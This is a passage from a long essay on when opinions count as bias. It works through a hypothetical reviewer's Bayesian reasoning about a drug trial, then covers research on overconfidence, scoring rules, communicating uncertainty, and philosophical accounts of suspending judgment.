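| Total | 1 | | 0.21125 |

Since the trial came out positive, Boyd needs to work out each possibility's share of the total, 0.21125. The two rows with a flawed trial add up to 0.15, or 71 percent. The two rows in which the remedy works add up to 0.0355, or 16.8 percent. So Boyd should now be more than twice as suspicious of the trial as before, and more than three times as confident in the remedy.

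He should be more suspicious because a sound trial of such an unpromising remedy would be positive only about 9 percent of the time, while a flawed one would be positive 50 percent of the time. A negative result would have lowered the chance of a flaw to 19 percent. The reviewer who trusted the small negative trial and doubted the small positive one could therefore have reasoned correctly, even if the two reports described identical methods.

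Someone who thinks highly of the remedy should show the opposite pattern. The next table gives the chance that people assign to a flaw when they all start at 30 percent but disagree about the remedy.

| Prior that the remedy works | Chance of a flaw after a positive result | Chance of a flaw after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71% | 19% |
| 50% | 34% | 27% |
| 95% | 22% | 47% |

Hahn and Harris make the same point in general terms. A surprising report should lower both people's confidence in what they believed and their trust in whoever made the report. Hahn and Harris reject the principle that people should give evidence the same weight whatever they already believe, at least when the evidence is someone else's word. They also describe how judging sources by existing beliefs sometimes goes badly wrong. In a computer simulation by the philosopher Erik Olsson, agents simultaneously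 updated their beliefs about a question and about one another's reliability. Some ended up believing something false and distrusting everyone who disagreed, but most converged on the truth.

In Boyd's case, however, people with different priors should give the result the same weight as evidence about the remedy. A positive result has a probability of 0.71 if the remedy works and 0.185 if it doesn't, so its likelihood ratio is about 3.8. (This 0.71 is unrelated to the 71 percent chance of a flaw.) An enthusiast who starts at 95 percent should also multiply his odds by 3.8, since he agrees with Boyd about how often trials are flawed and how they behave. The two can disagree sharply about whether this trial was flawed without either being biased.

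But Boyd can't leave his credence at 5 percent unless he is certain that the trial is flawed. Nor can he lower it, the way supporters of the death penalty in 1979 said they had done after reading the details of an unwelcome study. Even a reviewer who starts at 1 in 1,000, and who should therefore think the trial about 81 percent likely to be flawed, should raise her credence in the remedy to almost 4 in 1,000.

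### Counting an opinion twice

Another reviewer, Ford, accepts all of Boyd's numbers. She correctly works out that the trial is 71 percent likely to be flawed. Then she tells herself that such a doubtful trial can't count for much, and works out her credence in the remedy again, using 71 percent in place of 30 percent as the starting chance of a flaw. On those figures, the probability of a positive result is

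0.29 × 0.80 + 0.71 × 0.50 = 0.587 if the remedy works, and

0.29 × 0.05 + 0.71 × 0.50 = 0.3695 if it doesn't.

The likelihood ratio falls from 3.8 to 1.6, and her credence rises from 5 percent to only 7.7 percent, instead of 16.8.

The mistake is easy to miss because each step sounds careful. Ford thought the trial was 71 percent likely to be flawed largely because she had a low opinion of the remedy. When she combines that figure with the same low opinion, she counts the opinion twice. If the trial was flawed, its result is no evidence about the remedy, and she should stay at 5 percent. If it was sound, she should go up to about 46 percent. The correct way to use the 71 percent is to weight these two figures by 71 and 29 percent, which gives 16.8 percent again.

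If someone who worked on the trial had told Ford about problems with it, and she had therefore put the chance of a flaw at 71 percent before she saw the result, then 7.7 percent would be right. Starting from 71 percent would also be right if the same researchers, with the same habits, went on to test an unrelated remedy. So nobody can tell from the number alone whether she made a mistake, and an editor would have to ask how she got it.

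Lord and colleagues saw something like this in their students. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, quotes their view that the students' main failing was their "readiness to use evidence to bolster the very theory or belief" that had seemed to justify their biased judgment of the studies, rather than the biased judgment itself. A student who doubts a study because it contradicts her belief can't then treat the study's weakness as new support for that belief. Ford's credence at least moves in the right direction, but if she makes the same mistake with every new trial, her opinion will take far longer to correct than it should.

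An opinion becomes a bias when someone relies on it more than the evidence for it justifies. Boyd and Ford have the same opinion, and hers is no stronger than his, but she relies on it in this way. Her method gives whatever she believes about a remedy more weight than the evidence against it.

### Scientists and studies they disagree with

In 1993 Jonathan Koehler published two experiments on how scientists judge studies that contradict their beliefs. In one, he gave graduate students in science weak or strong beliefs about two made-up issues, then showed them studies of high or low quality. According to MacCoun, the students rated studies more favorably when the results fitted their new beliefs, especially when those beliefs were strong.

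For the other experiment, Koehler sent materials to scientists on both sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception. Ersby (2013), in *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*, reports that roughly 74 of the 195 parapsychologists (38 percent) and 39 of the 131 skeptics (30 percent) replied. They read about an invented experiment in which one person tries to send an image to another by telepathy. Koehler varied the result and the quality of the methods, such as how the researchers chose images at random and kept sender and receiver apart.

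Both skeptics and parapsychologists gave higher ratings to studies that supported their views. The tendency was somewhat stronger among the skeptics, though the difference was marginally significant. In their written comments, skeptics criticized the good study less than the bad one, but parapsychologists criticized both equally.

By Boyd's figures, people who reason perfectly would show much the same pattern, so it doesn't prove that scientists are biased or that skeptics are the most biased. Someone almost certain that the remedy fails should put the chance of a flaw at about 81 percent after a positive result and 18 percent after a negative one. Someone almost certain that it works should say 21 and 52 percent, a much smaller gap. The gaps differ because sound trials produce false positives only 5 percent of the time but miss working remedies 20 percent of the time. A positive result therefore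 surprises a doubter more than a negative one surprises a believer.

This defense doesn't cover everything the scientists may have done. An unwelcome result can be a reason to suspect a hidden flaw, but it isn't a reason to think worse of a method that the report describes in full. If a skeptic rated the same way of choosing images as sloppier when the result was positive, she was distorting the facts. Her overall rating doesn't show whether she did this or only suspected a flaw that the report left out. The same doubt applies to the finding in Masnick and Zimmerman's *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief* that 94 participants rated a study's methods more highly when it confirmed their predictions.

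Celniker and Ditto's *Of preferences and priors* reports four experiments, with 4,010 participants, that separate some of these possibilities by hiding a study's result from some participants. The paper counts the influence of prior beliefs as bias, along with that of preferences. This seems too harsh on prior beliefs. Boyd would put the chance of a flaw at 30 percent before he saw the result and 71 percent afterwards, and he would be right both times. The effect of preferences is much harder to defend, because wanting a policy to work has no bearing on whether a study of it was sound.

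### Looking harder at counterevidence

People also spend more effort on evidence they dislike. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker.

Kelly defended part of this behavior in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008). Evidence supports a claim less strongly when it has other good explanations, and people usually have to look for those explanations. Someone who examines an unwelcome study closely is more likely to find another explanation for its results. Ignoring that explanation would be unreasonable, because it is now part of her evidence. She can therefore give the study less weight than a welcome one of the same quality, and her belief will fit everything she knows. Spending more time on counterevidence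 isn't obviously wrong either, since scientists also work harder on results that don't fit an established theory.

According to MacCoun, Mahoney ran one of the earliest experiments on scientific reviewing in 1977. He asked experts in behavior modification to review manuscripts that described the same methods but reported different results. Reviewers who disliked the results were significantly more likely to notice a relevant typing error that Mahoney had made by accident. Their dislike may have made them look harder, but the error they found was real.

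Kelly's argument works for each flaw that a reviewer finds, but it doesn't justify the reviewer's opinion of the whole literature if she forgets how she searched. Suppose 30 percent of positive trials and 30 percent of negative trials are flawed, and she checks only the positive ones. Each flaw she finds is a good reason to discount that trial. But if she treats "no flaw found" as "no flaw", she will trust the negative trials too much, even though every flaw she found is real. She could avoid this by checking a few negative trials just as closely, or by remembering that she hasn't checked any.

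### What if the opinion came from bias?

All of this assumes Boyd's 5 percent, and a critic should challenge that assumption most strongly. Mr. T, the evaluator who thinks women are naturally bad at abstract thinking, could use the same arithmetic. He starts with a low credence that Mary is suited to mathematics. When he sees her exceptional grades, he concludes that somebody probably marked them generously, and he raises his opinion of her only a little. If Boyd's reasoning is sound, Mr. T's seems to be sound too, even though his conclusion still depends on his prejudice and the calculation only makes it look respectable.

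One reply is that a prior needs support like any other opinion. Hahn and Harris point out that when evidence arrives gradually, a prior summarizes the earlier evidence. Boyd can produce a hundred trials, and Mr. T would have to produce something comparable about women in mathematics. If he can't, his opinion is undeserved, which is one way the Supreme Court said an opinion could be a bias. This reply deals with Mr. T fairly well, but it doesn't fully clear Boyd, because biased people may have reported the earlier evidence. Suppose reviewers like Ames misreported fifteen successful trials as failures. The true record is then 20 successes in 100, and someone who started from 20 percent would reach 49 percent after the new trial, while Boyd would reach only 16.8 percent because he accurately summarized a false record.

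Another reply is that accurate reports of new trials will eventually correct a bad prior, as they would correct Boyd's if he were wrong about the remedy. They also bring people with different priors together. Two people who start at 5 and 20 percent are 32 points apart after one positive trial, but only 6 points apart after four independent ones, at 92 and 98 percent. But this works only if both weigh the new trials correctly, and someone whose prior came from prejudice may well be prejudiced in weighing evidence too. Correction also takes time. Mary needs a decision this year, and Mr. T might change his mind only after he has seen enough successful women.

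The objection shows that an opinion can carry a bias from one judgment to the next, even when the person reasons perfectly in between. That doesn't make having an opinion a bias, since an accurate record produces opinions in the same way. Starting everyone at 50 percent wouldn't help either, because a reviewer who did so would have to justify ignoring the ninety-five failures.

Kennedy's disagreement with the majority in *Liteky* bears on what the accuser has to prove. If the source of an opinion matters most, the company should investigate where Boyd's 5 percent came from. If his ability to set the opinion aside or revise it matters most, the company should find out what he does with contrary evidence. Both are worth checking, because a person who picked up a view from prejudiced parents may since have tested it properly, and one who formed a view from excellent evidence may now ignore any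 evidence against it.

MacCoun thinks people can sometimes defend letting their beliefs color how they interpret evidence, as long as they make the conditions explicit. Boyd can do this by reporting his starting figure of 5 percent separately from the new trial's likelihood ratio. An editor who distrusts that figure can then replace it with her own. If she starts at 20 percent, she will get 49 percent, or 79 percent if she starts at 50.

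## Conveying false certainty

Boyd's 5 percent gives an editor a number that she can adjust. Cole's "certainly" doesn't.

False certainty is more confidence, felt or expressed, than the evidence supports. A person can feel it without expressing it. Suppose that another reviewer, Grant, has forgotten the five successes and is convinced that the remedy is useless. His journal doesn't allow "certainly" in reviews of small trials, so he writes that the remedy probably doesn't work. Boyd wrote the same sentence, and it doesn't mislead readers about the remedy, but Grant is still more confident than the evidence supports. Cole expresses false certainty without feeling it if she privately gives the remedy a small chance and writes "certainly" only to please editors.

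Grant's choices could still show that he is too sure of himself. Missing a flight is worse than waiting for one, so the less sure someone is of how long the drive to the airport takes, the earlier she should leave. *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* applies this idea to estimates. When guessing too high and guessing too low weren't equally bad, people adjusted their guesses, but by less than they should have, given how little they knew. Unless they didn't understand how to allow for the difference, they were too sure of themselves and didn't just sound that way.

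### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) points out that psychologists had used "overconfidence" to mean three different things. Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one actually did, as when a student believes she got five quiz questions right but got only three. Overplacement is wrongly thinking that one did better than other people. Overprecision is being too sure that one's belief is true, even if the belief is unflattering, as when a student is certain she failed a test that she passed.

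Many experiments couldn't separate overestimation from overprecision. In one from 1977, people chose whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone and said how likely they were to be right. Anyone too sure of her answer was both overestimating her performance and being overprecise.

Moore and Healy therefore gave 82 people 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. On the hard quizzes, participants got 0.7 questions right on average and thought they had got 1.5. On the easy ones, they got 8.9 and thought they had got 8.6. When they compared themselves with a randomly chosen earlier participant, they made the opposite errors, rating themselves too high on the easy quizzes and too low on the hard ones.

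People can show this pattern without being vain. Suppose a student expects to get five questions right, but finds the quiz horrible and feels she got only one. She knows such feelings are unreliable, so she sensibly guesses two. If she did get one, she has overestimated her score. She knows even less about how others did, so her guess for them stays closer to five, perhaps three, and she concludes that she did worse than them. Both errors come from combining a prior with weak evidence, as Boyd does.

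Overprecision is harder to excuse. Participants also assigned a probability to each of the eleven possible scores, under a rule that paid best, on average, for honest answers. For each person, Moore and Healy found the range of scores given a total probability of about 90 percent. The true score fell inside that range only 73 percent of the time. Participants were overprecise on both easy and hard quizzes, whether they were predicting their own scores or someone else's. Moore and Healy admit that their theory doesn't explain this overprecision.

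### How sure the experts are

Researchers usually measure overprecision by asking for a range, for example one that a person is 90 percent sure contains the length of the Nile. Such ranges should miss one time in ten, but in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* they missed about two times in three. Soll, Palley and colleagues find in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that people realize there is a lot they don't know, but don't know how to allow for it and put too much probability close to their favorite answer.

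Experts who make the same kind of forecast repeatedly can still be overconfident. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, studied 14,800 forecasts of the American stock market by companies' chief financial officers. Each officer predicted the return over the next year and gave a range that was supposed to have an 80 percent chance of containing the actual return. The actual return fell within the range 31.5 percent of the time.

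The number of forecasts makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because hundreds of officers were predicting the same market. None of the 280 who answered in early 2008 foresaw the crash, but their misses amount to a single surprise. The ranges look too narrow even without counting how often returns fell inside them. They averaged 14 percentage points wide, while a range covering the middle 80 percent of yearly returns since 1950 would be about 41 points wide.

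The officers did learn something from their mistakes. After a miss, they widened their next range by about 2 points on average. They widened it by 3 points after the first miss, but by the ninth the researchers found no effect.

Economists who forecast for a living are also overconfident. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports on a study of 16,559 forecasts made since 1968 for the Survey of Professional Forecasters, an American survey about the economy. The forecasters were 53 percent confident on average and right 23 percent of the time. When they were completely confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time.

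A more favorable analysis of the same survey, Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compares the squared errors of growth and inflation forecasts with those implied by the forecasters' stated uncertainty. For forecasts one to two years ahead, the actual squared errors were two to four times as large as implied, though for inflation the excess could have been chance. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the same forecasters were if anything underconfident. A single average across both horizons hides this difference.

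The largest study of government officials is *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman. Almost 1,900 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners estimated the chances that statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Statements they called 90 percent likely were true 57 percent of the time. When they gave a chance of 0 or 100 percent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

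These were quick answers to a survey, and officials presumably take more care at work. Experts clearly aren't overconfident in every setting. Friedman cites an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. Hospital residents also seemed underconfident in *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination*. They answered 81 percent of the questions correctly but said they were confident about only 64 percent of their answers. This result is weaker evidence, since a resident who is 75 percent sure may reasonably decline to call herself confident.

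### What false certainty costs

Researchers measure how bad a forecast was with scoring rules, which assign a penalty based on the stated probability and what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the person gave to what happened. Lower is better for both scores.

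Suppose several people say how likely it is that a remedy of this kind works, before anyone has tested it. The right credence is 5 percent, since 5 of the earlier 100 worked. Someone who says 5 percent gets a Brier score of 0.95² = 0.9025 if the remedy works and 0.05² = 0.0025 if it doesn't. Her expected score is therefore

0.05 × 0.9025 + 0.95 × 0.0025 = 0.0475.

The same method gives the other figures in the table.

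| Stated probability that it works | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.20 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0500 | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.0500 | infinite |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.69 |

Under both rules, people do best on average by stating the right credence. For the Brier score, this is easy to see. If the right credence is *q* and someone says *p*, her expected score is

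*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first part comes from the uncertainty of the case, so nobody can avoid it. The second part is the penalty for giving the wrong number. This penalty is 0.0025 for someone who says 0 percent and 0.2025, or 81 times as much, for someone who says 50 percent.

By the Brier score, Cole's certainty would be a very small fault before the trial and a larger one afterwards. On Boyd's figures, the positive result raises the right credence to about 17 percent, which increases the penalty for saying 0 percent from 0.0025 to about 0.028.

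Under the logarithmic score, 0 percent is the worst answer she could give. One remedy in twenty will work, and the penalty for having called that success impossible is infinite. Even "1 in a million" has about the same average penalty as "50 percent". Both rules score 5 percent best, but they rank false certainty and the noncommittal 50 percent in opposite order.

The more appropriate rule depends on how much harm a mistake can do. A patient deciding whether to buy the remedy tonight probably wouldn't buy it at either 5 percent or 0 percent, so Cole's exaggeration does her little harm. But it could mislead a charity deciding whether to fund a large trial. If the trial costs $1 million and would bring $50 million in benefits if the remedy works, a 5 percent chance is worth $2.5 million, so the charity should fund the trial, but it won't if it believes Cole. Anyone whose credence is 0 should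 also be willing to bet her house against a dollar that the remedy fails. The Brier score can never exceed 1, so it suits cases in which even the worst mistake does limited harm, while the logarithmic score suits cases in which one confident mistake can ruin someone.

Cole is also penalized only lightly because what she says is close to the truth. The NATO officials' answers were often far from the truth. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 percent of them did worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering "50 percent" to every question. According to Jeffrey Friedman, they could tell fairly well which statements were more likely than others, but their overconfidence canceled out the benefit. He calculates that 96 percent of them would have scored better by being less certain every time.

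Some officials, chosen at random, spent about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. They scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest (lower is better), mostly because they became more cautious. Nobody tested whether the improvement lasted.

### Is it a bias if it favors no side?

Suppose again that Cole is as quick to write "certainly works" as "certainly does not work", no matter who makes the remedy. People could reasonably disagree about whether she is biased.

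One argument against calling her biased is that she has no favorite. The company can't complain that she treats its remedy worse than a competitor's. If she were a judge, she would be impartial in the usual sense, since her overconfidence could hurt either party. The functional account also seems to support this verdict. On that account, a bias selects among conclusions that fit the evidence, but Cole and Boyd reach the same conclusion and she merely states it more strongly. Johnson could reply that "certainly fails" and "very probably fails" are different conclusions, but that doesn't help much, because only the second fits a record of five successes in a hundred.

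The case for calling her biased is that people ought to be as confident as their evidence warrants, and she is regularly more confident than that. Breaking a norm in the same way each time meets Kelly's definition, unless one adds that a bias must treat like cases differently. Her overconfidence is probably also an "avoidable systematic error", Hanson's definition, at least the part that two minutes of reading would remove. Bostrom's definition depends on the cause. If a wish to sound like an expert pushes her toward certainty on every question, that wish is a non-rational factor, though it's debatable whether "toward certainty" counts as a single direction.

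Psychologists often define bias in a way that includes false certainty. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* uses a "Bias Index", which is people's average confidence minus their average accuracy. Cole would score high on it even if she had never favored anybody.

The financial officers' answers to one survey question suggest a better way to settle it, which is to check their forecasts and their ranges for bias separately. On average they predicted a market return of 5.0 percent, and the average return was 5.0 percent, so their forecasts were unbiased in the statistician's sense. But their ranges implied that yearly returns have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of 5.5 percentage points, and the true figure was 17.1. As estimates of how far the market might stray from their forecasts, the ranges were badly biased, always toward too small a number. *Deliberation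 in Guesstimation* makes a similar separation by removing the errors that participants shared, and finds that their guesses still varied much more than they had expected.

Both sides are therefore partly right about Cole. She is biased about her own reliability, because she favors the answer that she can hardly be wrong, but she isn't biased against the remedy. The accuser should say which bias he means, since an editor would deal with them differently. If Cole is merely overconfident, the editor can move all her figures toward the middle, much as Jeffrey Friedman advises people to treat something they think likely as closer to 60 percent than 90. If she dislikes the company, that correction would be wrong whenever she reviewed its competitors.

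Overconfidence may also rarely be neutral. For some questions, Friedman gave half the officials one version, such as whether ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and the other half the reverse. The average answers to the two versions should have added up to 100 percent, but they added up to 110. The officials leaned toward whichever statement they read, so their errors had a direction, though not a political one.

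Overconfidence also makes people slower to change their opinions. Four independent positive trials would raise Boyd's confidence in the remedy to 92 percent, but someone who began at 1 in 1,000, with no better evidence than his, would reach only 18 percent. Boutros and colleagues observed a similar pattern. After a miss, the officers whose early ranges had been the worst widened their next range by only 3 percent, while those whose early ranges had been the best widened theirs by 24 percent. So even if Cole is equally overconfident for and against remedies in general, her overconfidence about this one will continue to count against it as new evidence comes in.

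The blog post *Doubt Certainty* describes this loop and concludes that people should usually take a feeling of certainty as evidence of cognitive bias. A commenter objected that certainty ought to go with fewer errors. The hospital residents' results support this objection, since they were right 91 percent of the time when they felt confident and 63 percent when they didn't. So feeling sure is normally a sign of being right, but a weaker one than it seems to the person who feels it.

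### What "probable" means to a reader

A reviewer with the right credence can still convey false certainty if readers take her words more strongly than she meant them. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent describes learning this as an American intelligence analyst. In 1951 he and his colleagues warned that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked him what odds they had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

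He and a colleague tried to fix the meanings. They began with eleven expressions and attached odds to each, but decided that such fine distinctions were more precise than the evidence allowed. Then they started from the odds and settled on five:

| Expression | Chance | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6% |
| Probable | 75% | 12% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10% |
| Probably not | 30% | 10% |
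| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5% |

By this table, Boyd's "probably does not work" means that the remedy has a 20 to 40 percent chance of working. Even after the positive trial, he gives it only 17 percent, which falls in a gap between the bottom two rows. His phrase understates his confidence that the remedy doesn't work, and the phrase in the bottom row would overstate it, so he would do better to write the number.

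Some colleagues liked the table, others laughed at it, and it never became official. Kent called his main opponents "poets". They thought a writer could convey only a general impression of such uncertain matters, and they argued that many readers were poets too and would miss a precise meaning anyway. Kent hated this argument but admitted that it was true, and a glossary does help only people who read and remember it.

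In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed people in the intelligence world and found general agreement about what "probable" and a few equivalents meant, but a lot of disagreement about the other terms. That would make "serious possibility" an especially bad choice, though not the only bad one.

Vague words also make false certainty hard to prove. If someone calls an attack a serious possibility and it never comes, she can say she meant 20 percent. But researchers can still detect false certainty by checking many statements. When Jeffrey Friedman had some officials answer in words, the statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 percent of the time, which is too often under any reasonable reading of the phrase.

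### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

Experiments give Cole little support if she defends "certainly" by saying that editors ignore people who hedge. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, that tested different ways of showing 5,780 people that a figure was uncertain. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, the best results came from calling the figure an estimate and giving the range around it.

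Later research mostly agrees. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on how much people trusted the source. Twenty-three of the studies showed no clear effect either way.

An average of zero can hide small effects in opposite directions. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, found that admitting gaps in knowledge made communicators slightly more credible, while reporting a lack of consensus made them slightly less credible. The audience's opinions also matter, according to Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*. They had predicted that the better the evidence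 fits what people already believe, the more trust a speaker would lose by admitting uncertainty about it. If that is right, Cole has most reason to worry about hedging when her readers already agree with her.

Trust also involves judgments of both honesty and competence. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* cites evidence that people who admit uncertainty may seem more honest but, to some, less competent. The same hedge could therefore appeal to an editor who wants an honest reviewer but put off a television producer who wants an impressive guest.

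Learning about uncertainty may also change how people act, even if they trust the speaker as much as before. In *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty*, participants read about a trial of wearing glasses as protection against COVID-19. Those who saw the uncertainty in the result were less likely to say they would wear glasses, but they had a better idea of what the trial had found. A health official who left the uncertainty out to get more people to wear glasses would be doing it by making them overconfident.

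Most of these experiments measure trust straight after people read a statement, before anyone knows whether it was right. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues looked at what happens later. They showed 800 people an invented announcement from a health authority that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. Only some versions admitted uncertainty. When the finding changed, the authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty at the start. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a similar result for a government representative who had spoken about how well vaccines worked.

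## Urging ignorance where a principle is well supported

Cole claims too much certainty and Dunn too little, and Bacon thought that both habits damage inquiry. In aphorism 67 of *The New Organon*, he complains of thinkers who decide too quickly, such as Aristotle, who raised new questions and then settled them so that nothing remained uncertain. He also complains of thinkers who "deny that we can know anything" and so begin "a wandering kind of inquiry that leads to nothing".

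Bacon aimed his second complaint at the New Academy, the skeptics who took over Plato's school. He admits that theirs is the more attractive mistake, because they let people follow some things as probable so long as nobody maintained them as true. Boyd's "probably does not work" would have met that condition. But Bacon worries that people who despair of finding the truth lose interest and drift into "pleasant disputations". He offers no evidence for this beyond the history of philosophy. Another complaint in the book fits Dunn better. Bacon says that people who can't find something out declare that nobody can, and so blame nature for their own failure.

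### "I don't know" and "nobody knows"

Urging ignorance means telling people that a question is open even though well-supported principles bear on it. Dunn is urging ignorance, since he gives no reason to disregard the hundred earlier trials.

Suspending judgment happens in a person's own mind, so someone can do it without urging ignorance. A reviewer who has never seen the record and writes "I don't know" is being honest, and she gives nobody a reason to ignore the record. If she writes "nobody knows", she is making a claim about a record she hasn't read. Someone can also urge ignorance without suspending judgment, as a tobacco executive does if he tells the public that the question is open while privately sure that cigarettes cause cancer.

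*An Account of Suspended Judgment as Suspended Acceptance* (Flamini, 2024) reports that the philosopher Jane Friedman argues that people who suspend judgment about a question are inquiring into it, and that many philosophers have criticized or modified this idea. It does seem possible to give up on a question and remain undecided. But the reviewer who waits for a large trial fits Friedman's description well, whereas anyone who believes Dunn has no reason to wait.

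Dunn might answer that he doesn't know whether the remedy works, and that people who don't know something ought to suspend judgment. Simion explains what is wrong with this defense in *Permissible Suspension and Evidence Resistance*. Suppose someone refuses, for political reasons, to believe what every climate scientist tells him. Knowing something involves believing it, so he doesn't know what they tell him is true. If not knowing were enough to justify suspending judgment, he could justify it just by refusing to believe them.

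Dunn might also say he meant only that nobody can be certain. That is true, and Boyd would agree. But an editor may well take "nobody knows" to mean that the remedy is about as likely to work as not. If she does, the positive trial will leave her 79 percent confident in the remedy, while Boyd, who used the earlier record, is only 17 percent confident. An editor who trusts Dunn would then side with the company, even though Dunn took no side.

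### A case that nobody has studied

If nobody had run the small trial and no patient had ever taken the remedy, Boyd would still give it a 5 percent chance of working, because he knows nothing that makes it more like the five remedies that worked than like the ninety-five that failed.

A critic can dispute the claim that Boyd knows nothing about the new remedy. Suppose 20 of the hundred remedies acted on a certain hormone, and 4 of the 5 successes were among those 20. If the new remedy acts on the same hormone, Boyd should start at 4 in 20. If it doesn't, he should start at 1 in 80. Finding a narrower group with a better record is a fair way to defend the remedy, although narrower groups contain fewer trials, so 4 in 20 is a less reliable figure than 5 in 100. It isn't enough to say that this remedy is unique, because the 95 that failed were unique too.

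A famous joke in medical research makes a similar point. Smith and Pell (2003), in *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*, searched medical databases for randomized trials of parachutes and found none. They suggested that the most radical champions of evidence-based medicine should take part in a double-blind, placebo-controlled crossover trial. (In a crossover trial, everyone gets a turn with the placebo.)

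Nobody needs a randomized trial of parachutes, because people already know how bodies fall and what happens when they land. A person who falls from an airplane without a parachute almost always dies, while only about one parachute jump in 100,000 is fatal. Researchers randomize patients mainly to rule out other explanations for a difference in outcomes, such as healthier patients having chosen the treatment. Differences between the people who fall with and without parachutes could not plausibly explain a gap this large.

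Real treatments occasionally come close. *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* discusses dostarlimab, a drug that doctors gave to patients with a particular type of rectal cancer. All of the first 12 patients had a complete response, meaning the usual examinations no longer showed any cancer. The trial had no comparison group. But even if half of such tumors disappeared without treatment, far more than actually do, 12 in a row would disappear by chance only once in 4,096 times. So what doctors already knew about untreated tumors could stand in for a comparison group. It is harder to tell whether these patients will stay well for as long as they would have after surgery, and finding out may take a proper comparison.

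### Hume on miracles

A principle can also outweigh direct testimony. In *Of Miracles*, Hume considers a witness who says he saw a dead man come back to life. Hume asks whether it is more probable that the witness is lying or mistaken, or that the event happened. He would believe the testimony only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event.

Suppose an event happens once in a million cases. A witness always reports it when it happens, but she also reports it once in every 10,000 cases when it doesn't. In a million cases, she will report it truly once and falsely about 100 times. Her report therefore raises the probability from one in a million to about 1 percent, but she is still almost certainly wrong. If a second witness, equally reliable and entirely independent of her, says the same thing, the probability rises to about 99 percent. Witnesses to marvels are seldom so independent,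 though. Hume adds that people enjoy surprise and wonder, which makes them too ready to believe such stories.

Hume's own arithmetic is cruder, since he says to subtract the smaller number of observations from the larger. By that rule, 100 observations against 50 would count as much as 50 against none, although a rule with 50 exceptions in 150 cases is less reliable than one with no exceptions in 50. He also calls uniform experience a "full proof" against a miracle, by which he probably meant only that a miracle's probability is very low. If he meant that it was 0, no number of witnesses could persuade him, but he allows that a stronger proof on the other side could outweigh it.

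Dunn would say nobody can know whether the dead man came back to life. Hume says it almost certainly didn't happen, and he describes the kind of testimony that would change his mind.

### Can someone be biased toward taking no side?

Dunn could be biased about the remedy even if he has no belief about it. Sherman (2024), in *Biased Suspension of Judgment*, uses cases of racial bias to show that people can suspend judgment in a biased way. For example, an employer might have two equally good references, one for a white applicant and one for a Black applicant. She believes the white applicant's reference. About the Black applicant's, she remarks that people sometimes forge references, so she would rather not form a view. She doesn't think forgery is likely. She says only that she can't rule it out, which is equally true of the white applicant's reference.

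Sherman compares such cases with skepticism about the external world. A skeptic doesn't have to think it likely that people live in a simulation because, according to Sherman, the skeptic cares only whether the evidence is conclusive. This focus on conclusiveness may also be why urging ignorance sounds so reasonable. Dunn is right that the hundred trials aren't conclusive, but hardly any evidence in medicine is. A reviewer who applied his standard to everything would have no view about any remedy, and applying it only to some remedies would require a reason.

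Sherman didn't set out to refute Kelly's view of skepticism, and Kelly (2024), in *Bias Defended*, replies that his account of bias allows for biased suspension of judgment. That account can cover the employer because she ought to fit her attitude to her evidence and regularly fails in one direction, by forming no view of Black applicants. She also treats like cases differently, which Kelly regards as typical of bias.

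In *Dogmatic Withholding*, Tucker uses Kelly's idea to criticize himself. He noticed that he took far fewer stands on political questions than most people, and he was secretly proud of it. But he found that when the evidence seemed to favor one side, he searched for more, "just to make sure" his sample wasn't slanted, and judged the arguments to be more evenly balanced than they were. He admits to exaggerating these faults. On his view, people may withhold judgment only when the reasons for doing so are at least as strong as the reasons for believing or disbelieving. A bias can push someone toward withholding judgment as well as toward belief.

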